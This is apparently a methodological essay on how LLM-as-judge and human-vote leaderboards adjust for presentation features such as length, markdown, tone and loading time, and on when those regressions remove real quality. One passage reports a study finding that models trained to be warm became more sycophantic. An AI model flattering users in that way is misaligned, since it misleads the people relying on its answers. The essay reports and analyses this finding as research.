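where d records which answer has more of each attribute according to the judge, w contains one weight per attribute, and b is a constant. One of the older judges, Gemma-3-27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness. An evaluator who used that judge for medical or legal questions would have reason to worry.

Like the style coefficients, these weights are observational, and overlapping attributes such as warmth and friendliness are hard to tell apart. A judge that prefers an answer overall may rate it as more polite for that reason. Cao and colleagues partly address this last problem by refitting all the judges on one shared set of attribute comparisons. The weights still differed, so the judges weigh attributes differently even when the regression uses the same comparisons for each.

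None of these studies changes politeness alone and measures a model judge's response. Such an experiment could use requests in which the user expresses no opinion, such as how to reset a router, so that agreement with the user can't affect the result. One version of each answer would add a courteous opening and closing, another would praise the user, and a third would express sympathy, with the instructions unchanged. A fourth version, with neutral sentences of the same length, would show whether the judge was reacting to the extra words. Until someone runs this experiment, evaluators have no sound basis for a politeness correction. Arena's sentiment coefficients don't provide one, because they describe human voters and put friendliness and enthusiasm on a single scale.

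### Warm answers and warm models

Even a good estimate for warm wording might not suit a comparison between models, because a rewrite makes a finished answer warmer, while training a model to be warmer can also change the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also made models more sycophantic. If a warm model makes more mistakes, a control for warmth may remove part of the penalty for them, as the control for hedges did for model A. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a warm model makes more mistakes. They can check by scoring its answers for correctness separately.

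The choice of tone measure also matters. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* compared empathetic answers with short neutral ones and checked several automatic measures against human judgments of empathy. Model judges asked to rate empathy agreed with people almost perfectly. An automatic warmth score called SW disagreed with the human judgments in most cases, so a regression using it could have adjusted many comparisons in the wrong direction.

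## Deciding which features count as nuisance

An evaluator can estimate a coefficient for almost any measurable feature, but the regression doesn't show whether the adjustment should remove that feature's effect. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, markdown and, unusually, loading time, which isn't part of an answer's text.

The judges are people who use Scale AI's chat application. They talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally shows them two anonymous answers side by side, one from that model and one from another. Both answers appear as the models write them, so users can see which is slower. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression with terms for the differences in token count, markdown elements and loading time.

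Users favoured longer, more heavily formatted and slower answers. The table shows how some models ranked without controls, with each control alone, and with all three. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | No controls | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
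| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margin of error. Controlling for loading time alone drops Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking five places, while using all three controls drops it only one. Long answers take longer to load, so a loading-time term on its own probably includes part of the effect of length, as the list term did on Chatbot Arena.

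### A bias, a cost or an accident

Scale AI suggests that users may read a long wait as a sign of deeper thought. If so, controlling for response time removes a bias. But extended thinking takes time and can also improve an answer. When Scale AI compared Claude models with and without it, the thinking versions did better on harder prompts and about equally well on easier ones. Some slow answers to the harder prompts may have won because they were better, and the control would then remove a real difference in quality from the win rate.

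Waiting also inconveniences the user. Caoui found that voters on LMArena liked reasoning models less than other models with the same benchmark scores, and attributes this to the reasoning models' slowness. This finding and Scale AI's can both be true, because holding benchmark scores fixed removes much of what reasoning adds to an answer, while Scale AI's coefficient may include it. Neither study varied the delay itself, which Scale AI could do by holding back randomly chosen answers for a few seconds.

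A model judge receives only the finished text, so loading time can't directly affect its verdicts. Any coefficient for loading time would have to come from differences in the text, and controlling for it could only remove the effects of quality or other features. Evaluators who use a model judge should leave loading time out of the regression and report speed separately.

The rise of o3 from ninth to fifth under the markdown control has a different cause. The interface through which Scale AI used o3 and o4-mini often returned unformatted text, and Scale AI showed users this text without asking the models for markdown. A company building a product on o3 could request markdown in its instructions, so the missing markdown is largely an accident of deployment. The control estimates how o3 would have done with as much markdown as its opponents. Rerunning o3 with a request for markdown would measure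 this directly, without assuming that markdown helps o3 as much as it helps other models. A model judge receives the same raw text, so the missing markdown can affect its verdicts too.

Scale AI's regression also includes a term for whether an answer came from the model the user was already talking to. This control is the easiest to defend because it concerns how the application arranged the comparison rather than how either model writes.

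### Testing possible criteria

Which features count as nuisance depends on the purpose of the evaluation, which evaluators don't always state consistently. Scale AI wants its leaderboard to reflect human preferences in natural conversation, but also to measure capabilities instead of "superficial aspects of presentation". A liking for headings belongs in a measure of preferences but not in a measure of capability. Chehbouni and colleagues use two terms from measurement theory that apply here. A measure lacks content validity if it leaves out relevant aspects of the concept, and discriminant validity if it also picks up other concepts. Removing the effect of headings reduces content validity if "quality" includes ease of reading, while keeping the effect reduces discriminant validity if "quality" means capability alone. An evaluator should therefore define quality before choosing the controls.

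Another criterion is whether the feature helps readers understand the answer or act on it. Headings help readers find the relevant part of a long answer, while an emoji after a tax calculation probably doesn't help them. Caoui found that bold text, tables and lists added most to an answer's appeal when users wanted information or practical guidance. This fits the idea that formatting helps people pick out facts and follow steps, but votes can't prove it, because people may also like formatting that doesn't help them. An evaluator could test this by asking readers questions about the answer and timing their replies. Usefulness also varies by task, so a feature that is a nuisance in one category of prompts may be a merit in another. On Compar:IA, for example, code blocks went with more wins in coding and fewer in writing.

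An evaluator might instead ask whether the feature can change while the content stays fixed. Bold text passes this test, while a hedge fails it when the claim it marks is doubtful. But loading time also passes, because a server can deliver the same answer faster or slower, and users have good reason to care about speed. The test shows whether an experiment can isolate a feature's effect, but not whether that effect is unwanted.

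Sometimes the prompt shows whether a feature is a nuisance. Caoui gives the example of a request for "a concise Python script", which shows that the user dislikes verbosity, and a request for a detailed, structured plan for a trip to Paris, which calls for lists or headings. A model that replies to the second request with one long paragraph hasn't done what the user asked, and controlling for markdown would reduce its penalty. Evaluators can leave the relevant feature unadjusted on such prompts, but this criterion doesn't help with the many prompts that don't specify a format.

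The last criterion is whether developers can easily add the feature to gain votes. A one-sentence instruction is enough to get more emoji. If users really do reward waiting, a developer could deliberately delay answers, which would make the product worse but raise its raw score. Controlling for the feature removes that incentive. But some easy changes help users, such as telling a model to put the conclusion first or to state the units. Being easy to add should count against a feature only when there is also reason to think the feature doesn't help readers.

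### Removing only the judge's excess over people

A model judge often stands in for human readers. In that case, one can argue that an adjustment should remove only the part of the judge's response to a feature that people don't share. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, make this argument and provide a regression for it. Let Z_h be the strength of people's preference for one answer over another, in log odds. The judge's preference is

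Z_l = β · Z_h + γ · X

X is the difference between the answers on a presentation feature, β is how strongly the judge's preference follows people's, and γ is the judge's additional response to the feature. γ is positive when the judge gives the feature more weight than people do and negative when it gives less.

Nobody can observe Z_h directly, but rearranging the equation gives

Z_h = (Z_l − γ · X) / β

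If there are no ties, Z_l is the log odds of the judge's verdict. The evaluator collects human votes on a sample of the comparisons and fits a logistic regression that predicts the votes from Z_l and X. The evaluator can then use the estimates of β and γ to correct the judge's verdicts on the other comparisons.

Suppose β is 1 and two answers have the same content, but one has more bold text. People prefer the bolder answer with log odds of 0.40, or 60% of the time. The judge prefers it with log odds of 0.50, or 62% of the time, so γ · X is 0.10. Subtracting this excess lowers the judge's win rate to 60%, matching the human rate. Ordinary style control would subtract the whole 0.50, lowering the win rate to 50%, which is 10 points from the human rate instead of the original 2. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing a feature that both people and judges value can widen the gap between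 them.

The researchers compared six model judges with human votes on about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Three features showed significant differences after correction for multiple tests. The table gives γ per standard deviation of the feature for three of the judges.

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −1.02 | −2.05 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.64 | −1.27 |
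| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.74 |

All six judges gave more weight to bold text than people did, and less to length and creativity. GPT-4o-mini's figures are about twice GPT-4.1's in every row, and GPT-4.1-nano's are three to four times as large. This suggests the judges weight the features similarly and differ mainly in scale, since a judge that gives more extreme probabilities has both a larger β and a larger γ.

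By this criterion, an evaluator should give less credit for bold text and more for length, whereas Length-Controlled AlpacaEval gives less for length. Maia Polo and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge. They suggest that the disagreement arises because they analyse individual verdicts, while the AlpacaEval researchers checked the ranking of whole models. In the AlpacaEval maintainers' comparison, however, an earlier GPT-4 judge chose the longer answer slightly more often than people did.

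The result for length may also be partly an artefact. The equation for Z_l has no noise term, but a real judge makes errors unrelated to human preference or the measured features. Its score therefore measures human preference imperfectly, so features that people like can still help predict their votes in the regression. If people like long answers, γ for length will be negative even when the judge gives length exactly as much weight as they do. The finding for bold text is more secure, because the same noise would lower its γ if people like bold text at all, yet the estimates are positive.

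Maia Polo and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects. On technical prompts, they found no significant differences between people and judges, although the smaller sample made differences harder to detect. Recalibrating the judges' scores, before adding any features, produced most of the improvement in predicting human votes. An evaluator with only a few hundred human votes should probably start with recalibration.

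Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, take a different approach at the UK AI Security Institute. (This is not the Dubois who worked on AlpacaEval.) They put human and model verdicts into one regression:

log odds that grader g prefers the first answer = β_0 + β_pair + β_g + s_g · Δ_len

β_pair describes which two models are competing, β_g is the grader's general tendency to choose the first answer, and s_g is the grader's own response to the difference in length. The judge's excess is s_judge − s_human. Unlike γ, which gives only the difference between the judge and people, this regression shows how strongly people themselves respond to length. An evaluator needs that figure to judge whether the human preference is reasonable.

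The paper uses only simulated data, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how biased real judges are. The regression also assumes that all the slopes s_g come from one distribution, which pulls a grader's slope towards the others when that grader has given few verdicts. With a small human sample, the estimated excess could therefore be too small.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people and models directly by measuring how often each chose the altered version of an answer. For reward models, the average gap was smallest for structure, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. An evaluator who based corrections on the reward models' gaps would correct heavily for jargon and vagueness, and only lightly for lists and headings.

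### When people are biased too

Subtracting only the judge's excess over human preference leaves any bias that the judge shares with people. Applied strictly, the criterion would also require giving slow answers extra credit, because people on SEAL Showdown favoured them and a model judge can't see the delay. Few evaluators would do that, because they doubt that the preference reflects anything worth rewarding. The criterion therefore works only for features on which the evaluator already trusts people's judgement.

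Chehbouni and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about that trust. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations of generated text, which found that researchers often left their criteria undefined and gave annotators vague instructions. If annotators had to guess what "fluent" meant, a judge that matches them has only matched their guesses. Studies of model judges have the same problem. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that used the same benchmark of summaries. One gave the judge a version of the original definition of fluency, one used a new definition, and one gave no definition.

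The human reference in these regressions can be something other than the ordinary voter. Maia Polo and colleagues note that their method also works with a consensus of several annotators or with another standard. An evaluator could use specialists who check every claim, or questions with known answers. The choice of reference determines what counts as excess. Layout can't make a wrong answer right, so if correctness is the only standard, nearly all of a judge's preference for clear layout counts as excess. An evaluator who wants to credit readability needs a reference that includes it.

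### How the reference changes the result

The association between formatting and quality can reverse from one set of reference labels to another. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues measured how often the answer with more of an attribute was also the one labelled better, using 17 datasets with labels from people, AI models or benchmarks. The table gives the results for all datasets together and the average size of each attribute's weight in the judges' verdicts. A weight of 1 is the average over all 87 attributes, and the sizes ignore whether the judge likes or dislikes the attribute.

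| Attribute | Matches the reference label | Size of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.94 |
| Calibration | 75.2% | 1.94 |
| Confidence | 65.2% | 0.83 |
| Politeness | 63.3% | 0.82 |
| Formatting | 61.2% | 0.41 |
| Verbosity | 58.7% | 0.80 |
| Hedging | 54.3% | 0.57 |

Formatting has one of the smallest average weights in the regression, though it had the largest positive weight for Mistral-Small-24B in a version where all judges shared the same attribute comparisons. Formatting could still have a large influence despite its small average weight, because a tidy layout may lead a judge to rate an answer as clearer or more complete, and the regression then attributes the effect to clarity and completeness.

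The answer with the more correct result matched the label more than half the time in every dataset. Presentation features matched it less consistently. The more verbose answer matched the label 79% of the time in Nectar, where an AI model supplied the preferences, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels come from a benchmark. Formatting showed the same reversal. Cao and colleagues attribute these reversals both to what the labels measure and to how each dataset's creators paired the answers. An evaluator could therefore find that a judge overvalues formatting on one of these datasets and undervalues it on another. The reference data should resemble the planned evaluation's prompts and answers, and its labels should measure the quality that the evaluator has defined.

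When two judges in the study chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure counts only comparisons where each judge gave the same result in both answer orders. Without that filter, the judges agreed no more often on attributes than on winners.

If judges detect similar differences between responses but weigh them differently, an evaluator can keep the judge and change the weights. Cao and colleagues refitted the weights to each dataset's labels, which raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. An evaluator could do the same and set the weight for formatting to zero. This makes the decision about nuisance features explicit, but the other weights still reflect the preferences of whoever supplied the labels.

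### Whose preference defines quality

Even a good sample of human votes averages over people who want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared these rankings with the overall ranking from all users. The average rank correlation was 0.43 when the rankings used Elo ratings and 0.04 when they used Bradley–Terry strengths. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

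The data can't support such a strong conclusion. These users wrote 59 different prompts on average, and the dataset has 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. Suppose everyone had identical tastes and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, or 0.58 in log odds. The variance of the true strengths would be 0.33, and chance would add a variance of roughly 1 / (6 × 0.25), or 0.67, to each user's estimates. The expected correlation with the true ranking would then be about √(0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67)), or 0.57, which is not far above the observed 0.43.

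The much lower figure for Bradley–Terry comes from the same votes, so different tastes can't explain the gap between the two methods. With so few comparisons, a model that happened to win all of its comparisons gets an extreme strength estimate, which probably makes the individual Bradley–Terry rankings very unstable. Gârbacea and colleagues could check this by splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the rankings from each half.

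Caoui's analysis, which pools votes from many users, is better evidence that tastes differ. Complex language made answers more attractive in mathematics and coding, but less attractive in most requests for practical guidance. An evaluator who knows the intended users should collect votes from them, or publish separate rankings for different types of request.

### A distraction or part of the product

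Scale AI treats style as a distraction from what a model can do. It cites research showing that training on human feedback has led some models to produce overly long or heavily formatted answers. A leaderboard that rewards such answers gives developers a reason to keep training models to write them. Capability is also harder to add later than formatting, so a company choosing a model may reasonably want to know which one reasons best and adjust the formatting itself.

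Caoui treats style as part of what users get from a model. Caoui estimates that the value of the available models to an average user rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of that gain overall and 71% in coding. In practical guidance, improvements in attributes such as tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain. These estimates use votes to measure value, so they count a preference for attractive presentation as a benefit even if the presentation misleads the reader. There is also evidence besides votes that style matters to users, since OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5 because many users still preferred GPT-4o's style.

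The two positions differ partly over how easily someone can change a model's style after training. Caoui notes that OpenAI lets users adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, but argues that developers largely determine tone and response style during training. The Arena-Hard-Auto experiments offer some support for this, since Gemini 1.5 Flash kept most of its bold text even when told to avoid markdown.

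An evaluator can test whether a style feature can be removed without hurting the content by giving all the models under comparison the same style instructions and checking the new answers for correctness and completeness. If a model drops its emoji on request and the content stays as good, a company can choose the style itself, so the case for treating emoji as a nuisance feature is strong. If the emoji persist, or the content gets worse without them, users get the model's style along with its capabilities, and the win rate should reflect both.

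## When adjustment removes quality

The regression may over-adjust for a feature even when an evaluator has good reason to treat that feature as a nuisance. A linear approximation shows how large the resulting error is and when the adjusted ranking is less accurate than the raw one.

### The error in a linear approximation

Suppose models A and B answer many prompts. For one pair of answers, let q be the difference in quality and f the difference in a presentation feature, measured in standard deviations. The judge's log odds of preferring A's answer are

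log odds = q + b · f

Here b is the bias that the evaluator wants to remove. Let Q and F be the averages of q and f over all pairs. The evaluator wants to know Q, but sees only the verdicts and f.

Now suppose that answers with more of the feature than is usual for the model also tend to be better than usual, with slope k:

q = Q + k · (f − F) + noise

Substituting this into the first equation gives

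log odds = (Q − k · F) + (b + k) · f + noise

A regression with a term for f therefore estimates a coefficient of b + k and an adjusted gap in strength of Q − k · F. Without that term, it estimates the raw gap, which is the average log odds, Q + b · F. The raw gap is wrong by b · F and the adjusted gap by −k · F, so adjustment reduces the error only when |k| is smaller than |b|.

The table shows the result for a true gap of Q = 0.30, with b = 0.10 and F = 1.

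| k | Coefficient | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

With k = 0.15, the true win rate is 57%, the raw rate is 60% and the adjusted rate is 54%. The adjustment replaces an error of 0.10 with a larger one in the opposite direction. With k = −0.10, which could happen if a model uses more formatting in its weaker answers, the coefficient is zero even though the judge is biased.

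Adjustment helps only if bias makes up more than half of the coefficient. The verdicts alone can't show whether it does, because the regression estimates only the sum b + k.

### What the approximation assumes

The derivation assumes that b and k are the same for all models and prompts, and that both effects are linear in log odds. It also treats the raw and adjusted gaps as if they were on the same scale, which is only approximately true in a logistic regression.

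Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. A logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29, so adding a term that helps predict the outcome moves the other coefficients away from zero, even without confounding. *Making apples from oranges* gives an example in which a randomised treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10, and a covariate's contribution to the log odds is spread evenly from −10 to 10. If the regression leaves out the covariate, the estimated odds ratio for the treatment is about 1.6.

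The distortion is small for typical style coefficients. If the feature's contribution to the log odds has a standard deviation of 0.25 and F is zero, a true gap of 0.30 appears as about 0.295 in the raw regression. If the standard deviation is 1, the gap appears as about 0.25. An evaluator can largely avoid the distortion by subtracting F from every f, instead of setting f to zero, and then comparing average predicted win rates.

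### Why equal formatting can mean unequal answers

The error −k · F is known in the statistical literature on "bad controls", variables that make a regression's estimate worse when included. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) includes the case where something unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome, which biases the estimate of the controlled direct effect. When the mediator is formatting, the unmeasured influence could be the care that went into a particular answer.

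Suppose model A usually formats its answers more heavily than model B. When two of their answers have equal formatting, A's probably has less than usual or B's has more than usual. If each model's heavily formatted answers also tend to be its more careful ones, the regression compares A's weaker answers with B's better ones.

Cinelli and colleagues describe the same effect in medical data. Infants of smokers had higher mortality than infants of non-smokers, but among low-birth-weight infants the relationship reversed. If a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

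Adjustment can overstate a gap as well as understate it. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of education and breast cancer in which adjusting for smoking raises the estimated difference in risk from 2 to 13 percentage points. That increase is an error only if the researcher wants the total effect, but Smit and colleagues add that an unmeasured cause of both the mediator (here, smoking) and the outcome can shift the estimate in any direction. In the worked example, if the better model formats less (F = −1) and k = 0.15, the raw gap is 0.20 and the adjusted gap is 0.45, so the adjustment exaggerates the better model's lead.

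### From differences within a model to differences between models

When the regression has a strength for every model, it estimates the style coefficient only from variation among each model's own answers. The k in the formula is this within-model slope. If better models format more, but each model's formatting is unrelated to the quality of its individual answers, k is zero and the adjusted gap is correct. Finding that strong models use more bold text therefore does not by itself show that style control removes quality. A regression without model strengths would also pick up quality differences between models, as it did for bold text on Compar:IA.

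The effect on the judge may also differ within and between models. Let b_W be the effect of a model's own variation in formatting, and b_B the effect of the average difference between two models. The adjusted gap is then wrong by

(b_B − b_W − k) · F

A few bold phrases may help an answer considerably, but a model that habitually puts half of every answer in bold may gain almost nothing from it. With b_W = 0.10, b_B = 0.02 and F = 1, the raw gap is wrong by only 0.02 and the adjusted gap by −0.08, even if k is zero. This could explain why the Llama variant that was told to use markdown everywhere fell below its base model on Arena-Hard-Auto.

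### Many correlated controls

With several features, the raw gap is too large by the sum of b · F over all the features, and the adjusted gap is too small by the sum of k · F. If one model leads by one standard deviation on each of ten features, and each feature has a k of 0.03, the adjustment removes 0.30 of real quality, which is the whole gap in the worked example.

Some measures are also consequences of the content. Cinelli and colleagues point out that controlling for a consequence of a variable partly controls for the variable itself. An answer that covers more points usually contains more different words, so controlling for vocabulary variety partly controls for coverage.

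Adding a seemingly harmless control can make another coefficient more biased, an effect called bias amplification. Suppose the variation in a model's use of bold text depends equally on how carefully it worked on the answer and whether it happened to use a template with headings. The template has nothing to do with quality and doesn't affect the judge. If the regression controls for headings, the remaining variation in bold text comes only from care, and k doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. If two models differ by one standard deviation in bold text but not in headings, the error also doubles.

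### Mislabelled tone and hedges

A script can count bold phrases almost perfectly, but labels for tone and hedging contain errors. Random errors shrink the coefficient by a factor r, the share of the measured variation that is real. They largely cancel in a model's average, so F stays about right, and the adjusted gap is wrong by

[b − r · (b + k)] · F

With b = 0.10, k = 0.15, F = 1 and r = 0.7, the error is −0.075, half as large as with perfect labels, because the label noise happens to offset some of the over-adjustment. If k were zero, the noise would leave 0.03 of the bias in place. When a regression also includes a correlated feature that is easier to measure, such as emoji alongside tone, that feature's coefficient may absorb part of the effect that the noisy label misses.

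Systematic errors are more dangerous because they don't average out. A script that counts "may" as a hedge will also count it in "tenants may keep a cat", where it gives permission. Suppose A and B hedge equally often, but A uses more legal language, so the script scores A's hedging one standard deviation higher than B's. With a coefficient of 0.25, the adjustment moves the gap between them by 0.25 because of words that aren't hedges.

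The label also has to match what the judge perceives. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) assumes that readers always perceive the tone the writer intended. That seems reasonable for a furious product review but less so for dry humour, which a labelling model and a judge may interpret differently.

### When the text determines its own style

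One way to remove k is to control for the content. The judge receives only the prompt and the answers, so anything that affects both the style and the verdict should be somewhere in the text. An evaluator could convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and add it to the regression.

To separate the effect of politeness from that of content, the evaluator needs polite and rude answers with the same control values. This requirement is called overlap, or positivity, and AlpacaEval can violate it for length. Controlling for the full text also violates it, because the words of an answer determine whether it is polite, so no rude answer has the same control values as a polite one.

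Gui and Veitch solve this by discarding the parts of the text that reveal only its tone. They train a language model to predict each text's outcome twice, once assuming a polite tone and once assuming a rude one, and use these two numbers as the only controls. Wording that reveals the tone but otherwise has no bearing on the outcome shouldn't change either prediction, so it is no longer controlled for. The evaluator can then check how well the two numbers predict the tone. If they predict it almost perfectly, overlap still fails.

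Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, describe the underlying trade-off. A detailed representation of the text leaves out less content, but makes it harder to find comparable texts with and without the feature. They derive a limit on the bias from whatever the representation omits:

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome, and ν is the typical size of the weights that balance texts with and without the feature. Both come from the data. The evaluator chooses C_Y and C_D, which describe how strongly the omitted content relates to the outcome and to the feature.

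Suppose a friendly tone appears to raise the win rate by 8 points, with σ = 0.45 and ν = 2. If C_Y and C_D are both 0.2, the bias is at most 3.6 points, so the true effect is between 4.4 and 11.6 points. A more detailed representation might lower σ to 0.40 but raise ν to 5. With the same C values, the bias could then be as large as 8 points, and the true effect could be zero. The extra detail is worthwhile only if it also justifies smaller C values.

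### One coefficient for different tasks

If the bias differs from task to task, a single coefficient corrects the average task. Even if k is zero, and if the tasks are equally common and the pooled coefficient equals the average bias, the remaining error is the covariance of b and F across tasks:

average of (b · F) − (average b) · (average F)

Suppose half the prompts ask for instructions and half for poems, and lists raise the log odds of winning by 0.30 per standard deviation in instructions but lower them by 0.10 in poems. Model A uses one standard deviation more lists than B in instructions and equally many in poems. Lists then add 0.15 to A's average log odds, but an adjustment that uses a single coefficient of 0.10 for both tasks subtracts only 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. If A had used the extra lists in poems instead, they would have lowered its average log odds by 0.05, and the adjustment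 would have subtracted another 0.05. Fitting a separate coefficient for each task removes this error.

### How closely preference rankings follow accuracy

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) tests whether all this matters for model judges on questions with known answers. The paper turns five benchmarks into free-form questions. A model judge sees two answers without the solution and picks the one it is more confident is correct. The paper ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these verdicts, then compares that ranking with the ranking by accuracy. The table shows the results for the judge gpt-oss-20b. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

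| Benchmark | Models | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 0.88 | 4 of 66 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 0.82 | 4 of 45 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 0.85 | 26 of 351 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 0.85 | 6 of 78 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 0.56 | 12 of 55 |

Agreement was high on every benchmark except SimpleQA, where the judge answered only 4.9% of the factual questions correctly. Controlling for length, headers, bold text and lists changed agreement little, though it improved somewhat on MMLU-Pro. Remeli and Hardt conclude that style has only a limited effect on rankings.

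That conclusion holds for their models, but it doesn't show that b or k is small. The models ranged from Qwen3 0.6B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers dropped models until the rest all differed in accuracy by at least 1 percentage point. When quality gaps are large, errors of b · F or k · F rarely change the models' order. On MMLU-Pro, a perfect adjustment could have corrected only four pairs. The researchers also asked the judge about correctness, which probably leaves less room for style to affect the verdict than a general question about which answer is better.

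The order of close competitors is much less secure. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from model judges were not systematically more or less sensitive to such removals than rankings from people. If removing so few verdicts can change the order, a small k can change it too.

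Remeli and Hardt also show that surface features can carry information about accuracy. In about 58% of their comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong. A ranking based only on these pairs still had an average τ of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. Part of the explanation is echo, their term for when a model keeps repeating itself or invents new questions after giving its final answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, answers with echo were less often correct.

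The judge o3 preferred answer A 65% of the time before echo was added to either finished answer. Adding echo to A lowered this to 29%, and adding it to B raised it to 81%, a difference of 52 points. In pairs where only one answer was correct, the difference was 7 points and not distinguishable from zero.

In the formula, both b and k are negative for echo, because the judge dislikes it and it accompanies wrong answers. A regression that controlled for echo would remove the penalty for some of a model's mistakes as well as for its repetition. A single coefficient would also correct too much where correctness decides the verdict and too little elsewhere. Sorting the prompts by task wouldn't solve this, because the difference depends on which answers are correct.

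### Checks an evaluator can run

**Prompted variants.** An evaluator can compare a model with a version of itself instructed to use more of the feature. If the content is equally good, Q is zero, so the raw gap estimates b · F and the adjusted gap estimates −k · F. The evaluator should adjust with the leaderboard's coefficient. Because the instruction may also change the content, the evaluator should also compare both versions on questions with known answers.

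An experiment that rewrites answers without changing their content can estimate b separately, and subtracting b from the regression coefficient gives k. If the coefficient is 0.25 and the rewrite effect, measured against other models' answers, is 0.10, the evaluator should subtract only 0.10 · F from the raw gap. In the worked example, this gives the correct 0.30.

For several reward models, *RATE* found that the simple difference in average score between long and short answers was much larger than the effect estimated from double rewrites. This suggests that much of the apparent preference for length came from other qualities of the longer answers. The double rewrites also suggest that OffsetBias, a model trained to correct length and other biases, improved less on length than it seemed to and may have begun to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

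On questions with known answers, the evaluator can test whether the style coefficient partly reflects accuracy by adding a term for which answer is correct. If the style coefficient falls, part of it reflected accuracy. The fall may understate that part, because adding a strong predictor increases the magnitude of the other coefficients. The evaluator can also check whether the model pairs that change order under the adjustment move towards the accuracy ranking. This check is more sensitive than correlating each ranking with accuracy over all models, which on Compar:IA was too imprecise to distinguish the raw ranking from the adjusted one. For open-ended prompts, trusted human labels on a small sample could replace known answers. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) uses such a sample to calibrate the win rates from a cheap judge.

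The evaluator can fit the regression separately for tasks such as coding, writing and advice, and check whether the coefficients differ by more than their margins of error. If they do, each task needs its own correction, or no correction where the feature helps readers.

An evaluator without a good estimate of k, the share of the style coefficient that is bias, can report how the result depends on it. Suppose one model leads another by 0.10 before adjustment, and the full style adjustment subtracts 0.25 from that lead. Their order reverses only if k is above 40%. For close pairs, publishing this threshold is more informative than publishing a single adjusted rank.

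The range should follow from stated causal assumptions. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, recommends writing down the rival assumptions and reporting the results separately for each. The paper uses the example of the wage premium for union members, because researchers disagree about whether occupation and industry are confounders or mediators. Across all possible sets of controls, one in five estimates was negative, which made the premium look fragile. But under each of six causal accounts, the premium was positive and statistically significant. Under a seventh, no set of controls in the data could identify it.

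Thirteen presentation features allow 8,192 sets of controls, and averaging over all of them would mix answers to different questions. If formatting reflects only a model's habits, k is zero and the ordinary adjusted gap is correct. If it also reflects the quality of the particular answer, the evaluator can't separate b from k using the observed features and needs rewrites or an independent measure of quality.
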